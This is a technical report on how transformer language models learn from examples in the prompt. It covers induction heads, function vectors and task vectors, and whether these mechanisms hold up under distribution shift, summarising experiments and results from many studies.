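# How language models learn from examples in the prompt, and whether the procedure holds when inputs shift

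## Learning from examples in a prompt, and what counts as a shift

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its output depends on the prompt, which is the text a user supplies, and on its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In in-context learning, a model uses information in the prompt to get better at a task while its weights stay fixed. Most experiments supply that information as worked examples. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) also count learning from reasoning traces and user feedback as in-context learning. Developers use in-context learning to steer models and build agents, and attackers use it to get around safeguards.

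The definition does not specify what happens inside the network. The procedure is the computation that turns the examples and the query into an answer. More than one procedure can produce the same answer, and they may give different answers only on inputs that nobody has tried.

### One prompt, three procedures

The natural continuation of the prompt "cat: cats, dog: dogs, book: books, dog:" is "dogs", and a network could produce it in at least three ways.

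The network could simply be copying. The word "dog" has already appeared, followed by "dogs", so the network repeats "dogs". This takes no knowledge of English and would work just as well on nonsense words. Induction heads are components that do this kind of copying.

The model could recognise the task. Its weights presumably already encode how to form plurals, which it learned from English text during training, so the examples only need to indicate that plurals are wanted. In some models, this indication takes the form of a function vector, an internal signal that makes the model perform the task even when the prompt has no examples.

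The model could instead fit a rule, computing a new link between inputs and outputs from the pairs themselves. Three pairs are enough to suggest "add an s". When the examples are numbers, the fitting may resemble gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error used in ordinary training. Here, the fitting happens within a single pass through the network.

With "dog" as the query, all three procedures give "dogs", so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. With "lamp", simple copying fails because there is no earlier "lamp", while the other two procedures give "lamps". The query "child" separates those two, because the stored task gives "children" and a rule fitted only to the three pairs gives "childs". Changing the examples also separates them. If the examples are "cat: catvo, dog: dogvo, book: bookvo" and the query is "lamp", the stored plural is useless and a fitted rule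 gives "lampvo".

The border between recognising and fitting is probably less sharp in real networks than in the example with plurals. Several procedures may run at once, and "add whatever ending the examples show" might itself be something the model picked up in training. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separate task recognition from task learning, the ability to capture a mapping not seen in pretraining. Under their strict definition of recognition, the prediction may depend on the set of inputs and the set of labels, but not on which label goes with which input, so shuffling the labels should not reduce accuracy. A looser definition seems more useful, since the pairing can also help to pick out a stored task (the same adjectives could illustrate synonyms or antonyms). Pan and colleagues found that large models can learn mappings to arbitrary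 symbols, but allowed that the models might be relating the new patterns to concepts from pretraining, which would be a more advanced form of recognition.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models in this report are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each position is called the residual stream, and in every layer the network's components read from it and add their outputs back to it. The final vector at the last position determines the model's prediction of the next token.

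Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (This "query" has nothing to do with the query at the end of a prompt.) The head compares the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j*, and the closeness of the match decides how much of the value at *j* reaches position *i*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\rho)}{\sum_s \exp(q_i \cdot k_s/\rho)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

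Here ρ is a scaling constant and *W* is a matrix of weights that maps the result back into the residual stream. The shares $a_{ij}$ add up to one. In a model that predicts the next token, the sums run only over position *i* and the positions before it. Depending on its weights, a head can select a position by its place in the text, such as the previous token, or by its content, such as an earlier occurrence of the same word.

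Feedforward layers work on one position at a time. They transform the information that attention heads have gathered there, and they may do much of the processing of stored knowledge, but they cannot bring in information from other positions. Anything an example contributes to the answer must therefore pass through attention, which is why researchers looking for the procedure often start with the heads.

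Because the components communicate by adding to a common stream, an experimenter can remove one component's contribution or replace it with another. In ablation, the experimenter removes the contribution by setting the component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measures how much worse the model performs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

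Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the corresponding value from a run on a different prompt, and measures how the output changes. If patching a value from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" moves the completion from "Rome" towards "Paris", that value carries information about the landmark.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result applies to the kind of prompts used in the experiment and is not evidence of how the model behaves when inputs shift to other kinds.

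### What can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or tasks that a model met in training and those it meets in use. The vocabulary is easiest to fix in small experiments where the researcher controls both sides. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, write a prompt as

$$(x_1, h(x_1), \ldots, x_N, h(x_N), x_{\text{query}})$$

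where *h* is the rule, the *x*'s are inputs and the model has to supply $h(x_{\text{query}})$. Training draws the rule from one distribution and the inputs from another. Either can change later, and so can things that the notation leaves out.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task shift | The rule is of a kind that training did not cover | Every training rule was a straight line; the examples now follow a parabola |
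| Covariate shift | The rule is familiar, but the inputs have a different distribution | The rules are still straight lines, but all inputs are twice as large |
| Shifted query alone | The example inputs are familiar, but the query comes from elsewhere | The examples lie between −1 and 1, and the query is 5 |
| Altered labels | Familiar inputs carry unfamiliar or wrong outputs | Film reviews carry "0" and "1" in place of "negative" and "positive" |
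| Changed format | The layout of the prompt | An arrow separates the words of each pair where training used a colon |
| Changed length | The number of examples | Training prompts had 40 examples, and the new prompt has 100 |

Papers differ on how much a task must change to count as shifted. Zhang and colleagues count any difference between the two distributions of rules, so linear data with a little added noise qualifies. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) defines a shift similarly, with one distribution over tasks for pretraining and another for use. The stricter sense in the table is the relevant one for judging whether a model can learn something new from a prompt.

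Under either definition, a task can be new without being shifted. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on random linear functions of 20 numbers and tested it on new ones. With 40 examples, the inputs alone amount to 800 numbers, so a test prompt almost certainly didn't resemble any prompt from training. The model still did well. But the new functions came from the same distribution as the training functions, so the result shows that the model generalises within a family of tasks, not whether it generalises to a different family.

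There are two ways to alter labels, and they test different things. In one condition, Pan and colleagues drew labels at random from the usual set, which destroys the pairing of reviews and verdicts but leaves the task easy to recognise. In the other, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, used consistently within a prompt, which keeps the pairing but removes the familiar names. This second condition also removed the natural-language wording around the examples, so a drop in accuracy could come from the change of labels or the change of format.

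Zhang and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples, and found that the error jumped when a test prompt was longer than those in training. They suspected that the cause was the vectors that mark each position. Training adjusts a position's vector only if some training prompt reaches that position, so the vectors beyond the longest training prompt keep their random starting values. If they are right, the jump is weak evidence about how the model fits a rule, because untrained position vectors could disrupt even a sound rule-fitting computation.

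These categories are harder to apply to a model trained on vast amounts of ordinary text, because nobody can list the tasks that such text contains. Anwar and colleagues note that there may be no obvious way even to measure how diverse those tasks are. A rule that looks unfamiliar to the experimenter may also have appeared somewhere in training.

### Matching an algorithm and running it

People in this field often confuse the claim that a model's outputs match those of a known algorithm on some set of prompts with the claim that the model runs that algorithm. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) separates the two with an old distinction from cognitive science, which it takes from Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent only if they do so with the same algorithm and the same functional architecture.

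The experiment by Garg and colleagues supports the first claim. It compared a transformer with ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear rule, which minimises the squared error on the examples. With 20 examples, least squares makes no error on this task, and the transformer's normalised error was 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's error fell to 0.0006. These results are consistent with the network having learned to run least squares, but they do not prove it.

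Zhang and colleagues showed why that does not follow. They analysed a much simpler network with a single layer of attention, for which they could work out exactly what training produces. Suppose each input is a single number, the rule is *y* = 3*x*, and the training inputs had an average square of 1. The trained network averages the products *x*·*y* over the examples in the prompt, divides by the average square of the training inputs, and multiplies by the query. In a long prompt with inputs like those in training, the average product is 3 and the divisor is 1, so the network correctly predicts 3*x* for a query *x*.

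If all the inputs double, their average square becomes 4 and the average product becomes 12. Least squares computes its divisor from the prompt, gets 12/4 = 3, and is still right. Training fixed the network's divisor at 1 in its weights, so the network predicts 12*x*. More generally, multiplying the inputs by *c* inflates the network's prediction by a factor of *c*². The two methods agree almost perfectly on familiar inputs, but a covariate shift is enough to make their predictions diverge. Garg and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure in full transformers. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly reports strong results where training and test match and failures in settings where classical estimators remain exact.

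Such a failure rules out least squares as the procedure, at least for those inputs, but it does not show that the network was merely memorising. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports further failures of regression-trained transformers under shifted prompts and describes them as consistent with memorisation rather than an algorithm. But the one-layer network computes the rule from the examples, using a constant that is correct only for the training inputs, so it falls somewhere between memorisation and a general algorithm.

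Outputs can still be good evidence if the test includes inputs for which the candidate predictors give different outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, compared a small transformer with four candidate predictors on sequences from both the training sources and new ones. They then ablated the connections between components one at a time to find the circuit that produced each pattern of output.

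Observing a network's behaviour, even on every possible input, may not reveal how it works. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same distribution for every input at a given delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. In a second experiment, they trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a running count was odd or even. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Networks with different group sizes might still perform the same algorithm, with the work divided differently among the units.

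A hidden difference between two procedures matters for robustness only if they disagree on some input that could arise. The worrying case is the one with the doubled inputs, where the procedures agree on the whole test set but disagree on later inputs.

### The question as it stood in 2024

In their 2024 survey, Anwar and colleagues describe two competing theories of in-context learning. In the first, it is a collection of pattern-matching heuristics, learned during training and closely tied to the training distribution. They include in this group accounts in which a model infers a hidden topic or task, or fits stored templates to the tokens in the prompt. In the second, it is learned optimisation, also known as mesa-optimisation. On this view, training is itself an optimisation process that produces a second learning algorithm in the weights, which the model then applies to the contents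 of the prompt.

They found neither theory sufficient. The pattern-matching accounts covered learning from demonstrations but not from feedback, and did not explain how a model could learn several tasks in sequence or how examples might support a really new task. Controlled experiments on simple supervised problems gave strong evidence for learned optimisation, but it was unclear whether training on language produces anything similar. Even for linear regression, researchers disagreed about which algorithm the transformer implements. The survey's first open question on the subject was whether either theory could extend to the full range of behaviour.

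Task recognition belongs with the first theory, and rule fitting mostly with the second. Copying fits neither very well, because it can work on sequences that were not in the training data but doesn't optimise anything. These categories also don't establish how robust a procedure is. Heuristics tied to the training distribution should do badly under a task shift, and a learned algorithm might do better, but the one-layer network of Zhang and colleagues fits a rule to its examples and still fails when the inputs double.

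They worried that developers who don't know how in-context learning works will struggle to predict how a prompt might change a model's behaviour after release, including whether it could bring out dangerous capabilities or defeat a safeguard. They judged the tools of 2024 too limited for a general account of the mechanism in a large model, and recommended case studies with artificial restrictions on the prompt and the task. The work they cited for this approach included the research on induction heads.

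## Copying what followed earlier: induction heads

Researchers understand copying by induction heads better than task recognition or rule fitting, because in very small models they can read the circuit directly from the weights.

### The circuit in two steps

Suppose a network has to continue the sequence A B C A B D A. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes the item there into the residual stream. Each position then holds both its own item and the previous one.

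| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A | B | C | A | B | D | A |
| Stored previous item | none | A | B | C | A | B | D |

In the second layer, the induction head compares the current item, A, with the stored items. The stored items at positions 2 and 5 match, and both positions contain B, so the network predicts B. Counting items would favour A, which occurs three times, while B occurs twice.

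The circuit needs two layers because a head scores each position using only the vector there and the vector at the current position. The vector at position 2 contains no information about the preceding A unless a head in an earlier layer has added it. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore can't form an induction head, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

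Gibson and colleagues reduced the circuit to two adjustable numbers, δ and β. They trained a simplified transformer on random sequences in which the next item depends only on the current one, and these two parameters came to dominate its attention. With $a_{ij}$ again for the attention shares, $s_i$ for the item at position *i*, and a square bracket that equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, the two heads are

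$$a^{(1)}_{ij}=\frac{e^{\delta\,[j=i-1]}}{Z^{(1)}_i},\qquad a^{(2)}_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z^{(2)}_i}\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{k<j}a^{(1)}_{jk}\,[s_k=s_i]\Big)$$

where the *Z*'s make the shares add up to one. The first parameter, δ, sets how strongly the first head prefers the immediately preceding position. At zero the head spreads its attention evenly, so each position stores a blend of the sequence so far. At very high values, each position stores only the previous item. The second parameter, β, sets how strongly the second head prefers positions whose stored item matches the current one.

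To see what β does, suppose δ is so large that the stored items are exact. Positions 2 and 5 then have a weight of $e^\beta$ each, and the other five have a weight of 1. The prediction is the average of the items, weighted by attention:

$$P(\text{B})=\frac{2e^\beta}{2e^\beta+5},\qquad P(\text{A})=\frac{3}{2e^\beta+5}$$

When β is zero, this is the plain frequency count, which gives A a probability of 3/7 and B 2/7. B becomes more likely than A when β passes about 0.41, and at β = 3 its probability is 0.89. As β grows, the network's predictions approach the proportions in which each item has followed the current one. If B had followed A twice and D had followed it once, B's probability would approach two thirds.

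Other circuits can produce the same copying. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of one in GPT-2, where an earlier head copies the position of the previous A and the induction head then attends to the next position. Both circuits copy the same item, but a change in how the model encodes positions might disrupt them differently.

### How much of in-context learning is copying

Reading a circuit from the weights is much harder in large models with feedforward layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. They fed a model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head counts as an induction head if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and makes the model more likely to predict that token. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language doesn't help the model predict them.

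"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads, including versions that match items loosely, might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this gain rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither change.

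The causal evidence came from small models. In models with only attention heads, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the gain from in-context learning. In small models that also had feedforward layers, ablations showed that induction heads contribute to the gain, but only suggested that they account for most of it. The researchers also let each head mix the previous position's key vector into the current one, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning.

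Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so their evidence there was mainly that the heads and the gain appeared together. They acknowledged that other heads that combine information across layers might form at the same time, and that these might account for more of the gain in larger models.

Later experiments give mixed support even in small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the single strongest induction head in small open models and tested how well the models could still complete a repeated sequence. In three models, this hurt performance significantly more than ablating random heads, but in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. Ablating the feedforward block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. Removing one head is a weak test of induction heads as a group, since the remaining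 ones may be able to take over.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened during training instead. Their method, HAPAX, stops a model from learning to predict any token it could get right by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The resulting one-billion-parameter model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random tokens. But it was almost as accurate on 34 tasks whose answers are not copied, such as naming a country's capital, averaging 19.5% against the ordinary model's 20.6%. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely affected copying, so training on fewer tokens did not cause the drop in copying accuracy.

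The HAPAX model's gain between the 50th and 500th tokens got worse over training, even though it was learning these tasks. This suggests that Olsson and colleagues' measure mostly reflects copying, and that its sudden rise is weak evidence of when other kinds of in-context learning develop. The main comparison uses one training run per method, and the HAPAX model still had some induction heads, which may have contributed to its success. Şahin and colleagues cite earlier findings that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for accuracy on tasks.

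### Copying sequences unlike those in training

An induction head compares vectors instead of looking up stored pairs of words, so in principle it can copy sequences that look nothing like the training data. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tested this in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. They trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers on sequences of random tokens in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice. Some tokens were much more common than others. In the shifted test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment was 25 tokens long.

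At first the two-layer network only learned which tokens were common, which lowered its error on familiar sequences but not on shifted ones. After about 2,000 training steps, both errors dropped sharply as the two layers began to work together. A one-layer network never got past the first stage. When the training data drew its repeated segments from a pool of fewer than 740, the two-layer network failed to generalise within 20,000 steps, and when the pool was small it memorised the segments instead.

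The test changed the tokens and the length of the segment but kept the same rule. Its sequences were also at most 64 tokens long, the length used in training. It therefore included no untrained positions, the suspected cause of the failures that Zhang and colleagues saw with longer prompts.

Song and colleagues then tested pretrained language models. In one task, the prompt labelled words as "sport", "plant" or "animal", and the model had to label another word. An altered version replaced each label with an arbitrary symbol, so that celery, onions and kale were all "!%". In another task, one of two named people gave something away, and the model had to name the recipient. The altered version replaced the names with symbols. The team removed the 50 attention heads that scored highest as induction heads and, for comparison, 50 random heads.

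With ordinary words, the models still performed well without their induction heads, but with symbols, removing these heads reduced accuracy far more than removing random ones. Song and colleagues suggest that the models answer familiar prompts from memorised facts, but combine those facts with copying when the prompt is unfamiliar. In one of their example prompts, the last item to label is "lettuce", which hasn't appeared earlier. Exact copying can't produce the label, because nothing has followed "lettuce" yet, and all three symbols have followed "is". Some other component has to link lettuce to the other vegetables before a head can copy the right symbol.

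The division between familiar and unfamiliar prompts is less clear in their experiments on mathematics. They used GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, and GSM8K-rand, their own variant of 12 of those problems with symbols in place of the names and items and random numbers in place of the originals. Each prompt began with ten worked solutions. Each pair of figures in the table gives the accuracy after removing induction heads, followed by the accuracy after removing the same number of random heads.

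| Model | Heads removed | GSM8K | GSM8K-rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 0 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| | 100 | 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.80 |
| | 250 | 0.01 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.76 |
| Llama3-70B | 0 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| | 100 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| | 150 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.61 / 0.98 |
| | 250 | 0.51 / 0.87 | 0.51 / 0.94 |

With 150 heads removed, Llama3-70B does much worse on the problems with unfamiliar symbols than on the ordinary ones, as in the labelling task. But Llama2-70B needs its induction heads for the ordinary problems too. Song and colleagues suggest that step-by-step solutions rely on copying because each step reuses earlier results. The intact models scored higher on GSM8K-rand than on GSM8K, so the symbols didn't make the test harder overall.

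For two heads to work as a chain, the later one has to read the part of the residual stream that the earlier one wrote to. Song and colleagues propose that many heads share one small subspace, or set of directions, for this purpose. They call this the common bridge representation hypothesis. In the ideal case,

$$\mathcal{V}=\operatorname{span}(W_{\mathrm{OV},j})=\operatorname{span}(W_{\mathrm{QK},k}^{\top})$$

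where $W_{\mathrm{OV},j}$ is the matrix with which an earlier head writes, $W_{\mathrm{QK},k}$ is the matrix with which a later head compares positions, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the shared subspace.

The researchers tested the hypothesis on repeated random segments and got similar results on the word tasks. Swapping the comparison matrices among the induction heads reduced the probability of correct copying only slightly, while replacing them with matrices from random other heads reduced it much more. The researchers also estimated the shared subspace and edited a quarter of all heads to either remove the subspace or use nothing else. Removing it badly damaged copying, but confining the heads to it did little harm. The subspace had only 50 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 5% of the dimensions in the other models.

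If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why copying can still work when the tokens change. The heads could handle a new symbol without having learned anything about its meaning, as long as its vector remains distinct within the shared subspace. Song and colleagues present this as a conjecture and allow that models may chain heads in other ways.

### When copying gives the wrong answer

Copying relies on repetition in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues expected induction heads to work outside the training distribution only as long as patterns from early in a text still hold later. One of their examples is the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". Their model got worse at predicting "Potter" while induction heads were forming.

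Exact copying also fails when the current item is new, like "lamp" in the plural example. In regression prompts, the query is usually a number that the examples don't contain, so a transformer that predicts the output well must be doing more than exact copying.

Copying must also fail when the right answer isn't in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues tested this with examples whose answers never matched the query's. Across their 34 tasks, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model scored 22.1%. On three tasks that involved whole sentences, the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. When a task has only a few possible answers, leaving out the right one fills the examples with wrong ones, so copying favours a wrong answer. The tasks hadn't changed, so part of the ordinary model's original score must have come from repeating answers in the prompt.

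A copied answer can look reasonable even when it's wrong, so *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses prompts in which copying a similar example and applying the mappings in the prompt give different answers.

### Copying by meaning

Some heads can match items that are similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier text that was to be translated next. Another head, tested on lines that each followed one of four templates, directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines that used the same template. Both heads also met the strict definition of an induction head, which is based on random tokens. These were individual examples, and the researchers couldn't trace the underlying circuits.

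In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for such heads. They used words that take up several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" is due, a head that copies token by token (a token induction head) should help predict "w", while one that carries the whole word (a concept induction head) should already be helping to predict "ax". To find concept induction heads, they patched each head's output at the position before "w" and measured the effect on the probability of "ax" one step later.

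The token heads and concept heads had little overlap. Token heads attended to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Ablating the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation. Results were similar in two of the other three models, but those for token heads were less clear in the third, Pythia-6.9b.

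When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b, the model paraphrased a sentence it had previously repeated word for word. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning. The two routes therefore produce the same output for ordinary words but can produce different outputs when the exact wording matters or when the text has no meaning to copy.

Copying by meaning also lets a model use more of a prompt, such as producing "potatoes" from "pommes de terre". But the prompt must still contain something with the same meaning as the answer. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo", but nothing in the prompt means Cairo, so producing it requires task recognition.

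## Recognising the task: function vectors

To name Cairo as Egypt's capital, a model must combine the country at the end of the prompt with the information that the examples are about capitals. Attention heads have to carry that information to the last position. In 2023, two teams captured it as a single vector. When they inserted the vector into a prompt without examples, the model often performed the task.

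### Summing the outputs of a few heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a crude version. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added the average to a prompt that contained only a new word. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the heads that carry the task:

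1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, each with several examples and a query. Average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the examples, so that the pairs no longer illustrate the task. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The head's score is the average rise over many prompts and tasks.
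3. Select the heads with the highest scores.
4. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for the task. This sum is the function vector. Add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt.

In symbols, let $a_k(p)$ be the output of head *k* on prompt *p*, $P_t$ the set of prompts for task *t*, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ the probability that the model gives the correct answer *y* on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$. Then

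$$\bar a_k^{\,t}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_k(p),\qquad \text{effect}_k=f(\tilde p\mid a_k:=\bar a_k^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y],\qquad v_t=\sum_{k\in\mathcal A}\bar a_k^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of selected heads. The same heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ. For GPT-J, the team selected 10 of the 448 heads. At the end of a prompt, these heads attend mainly to the outputs of the examples.

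The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues inserted the vector about a third of the way through the layers. They counted only queries that the model answered correctly with ten intact examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
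|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Shuffled examples help even without the vector, because they still show the layout and the kind of answer expected. This may also be why the vector works better with them than on its own.

### Replacing the whole hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, split in-context learning into two stages. In the first, the model turns the examples *S* into a vector θ. In the second, it applies the rule that θ defines to the query *x*, without looking at the examples again:

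$$T([S,x])=f(x;\theta),\qquad \theta=\mathcal A(S)$$

Here *T* is the transformer and $\mathcal A$ is now the computation that produces θ, which Hendel and colleagues call a task vector.

Their prompts put an arrow between each input and output, and end with an arrow after the query. The vector at that last arrow could contain information about the query as well as the task, so the team used a dummy query, such as "plum", and saved the arrow's residual stream from a middle layer. They then ran the model on the real query and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's residual stream at the same layer with the saved vector. Across 18 tasks and several open models, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of an ordinary prompt with examples, compared with 10–20% without the vector.

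To make a function vector, Todd and colleagues average the outputs of selected attention heads over many prompts, then add the result to the residual stream. Hendel and colleagues' task vector is the entire residual stream at one point, and it replaces the existing contents instead of being added to them. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found that task vectors tend to work at later layers than function vectors. They suggest that replacement, unlike addition, can erase the results of earlier layers.

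Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the vector would override examples in the prompt. They gave LLaMA 7B examples of one task and inserted the vector of another. With examples of the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

A task vector is not enough to show task recognition, because θ could contain the coefficients of a rule that the model has just fitted to the examples. Such a rule can't explain the answers about capital cities, which have to come from the weights. Nadaf (2026) provides more general evidence in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, having extracted vectors for 12 tasks in six models. The vectors worked best on tasks that a model could already do fairly well without examples or a vector, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87.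 Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities and do not teach new ones.

### What the vector contains

One way to inspect a vector is to pass it through the model's output layer, as if it were the final residual stream, and see which words score highest. Hendel and colleagues found words that describe the task, such as "capital" and "cities" for the capital-cities task, although these words never appeared in the prompt. Todd and colleagues found that the highest-scoring words for function vectors often come from the set of possible answers. But vectors they built from this vocabulary information alone did not reproduce the function vector.

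Nadaf's results make this kind of inspection look less reliable. Nadaf's vectors are the difference between the average residual stream with examples and the average without them. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy favoured incoherent sets of words. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the output layer could not recover the right answer from any intermediate layer when the model ran without a vector. In five of these ten cases, a small trained network could recover the answer, so the information was present in a form that the output layer could not read.

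The vector also seems to carry more than a list of possible answers. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that recognise the task from heads that learn the link between text and label. The experimenters built vectors from each group to steer book reviews towards labels such as "captivating" or "wrenching", and had a GPT model rate the results. Reviews steered with the task-learning heads consistently scored higher for coherence and for matching the label than those steered with the recognition heads. A function vector may therefore combine task recognition, in Pan and colleagues' strict sense, with information about how inputs and outputs pair up.

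Researchers disagree about what later layers do with the vector. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when inserted late, and inferred that they trigger nonlinear computation in the remaining layers. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train vectors that make the correct answer more likely. These vectors beat both kinds of extracted vector at every layer of Llama3.1-8B and kept some effect even when inserted late. Later layers acted on them mostly linearly, rotating those inserted early towards directions associated with the answers and rescaling those inserted late. However, training finds the vector that best steers the model, which may not be the one the model computes from examples.

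### Function-vector heads compared with induction heads

Both induction heads and function-vector heads could explain why examples help. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B.

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. The induction score comes from a test on repeated random tokens, like the one Olsson and colleagues used. The function-vector score is the causal effect Todd and colleagues defined, averaged over tasks. Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function-vector heads, respectively.

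In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers. But the two scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some of the function-vector mechanism, so a simple ablation can't separate the two.

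The first ablations had this problem. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of between 1% and 20% of a model's heads with their averages. Using prompts with ten examples each, they measured accuracy on 19 language tasks that they had not used to score the heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads.

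They then repeated the ablations, but when they removed induction heads, they spared any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

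This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the disagreement mainly to how in-context learning is measured. When they used the earlier comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads in models above about 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The HAPAX results also suggested that this measure mostly reflects copying.

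The choice of tasks probably matters too. Many came from Todd and colleagues' collection, which includes tasks such as giving antonyms and capital cities, where exact copying rarely produces the answer. The finding that few-shot performance (accuracy with a few examples in the prompt) depends mainly on function-vector heads may not hold for prompts that a model can solve by copying.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

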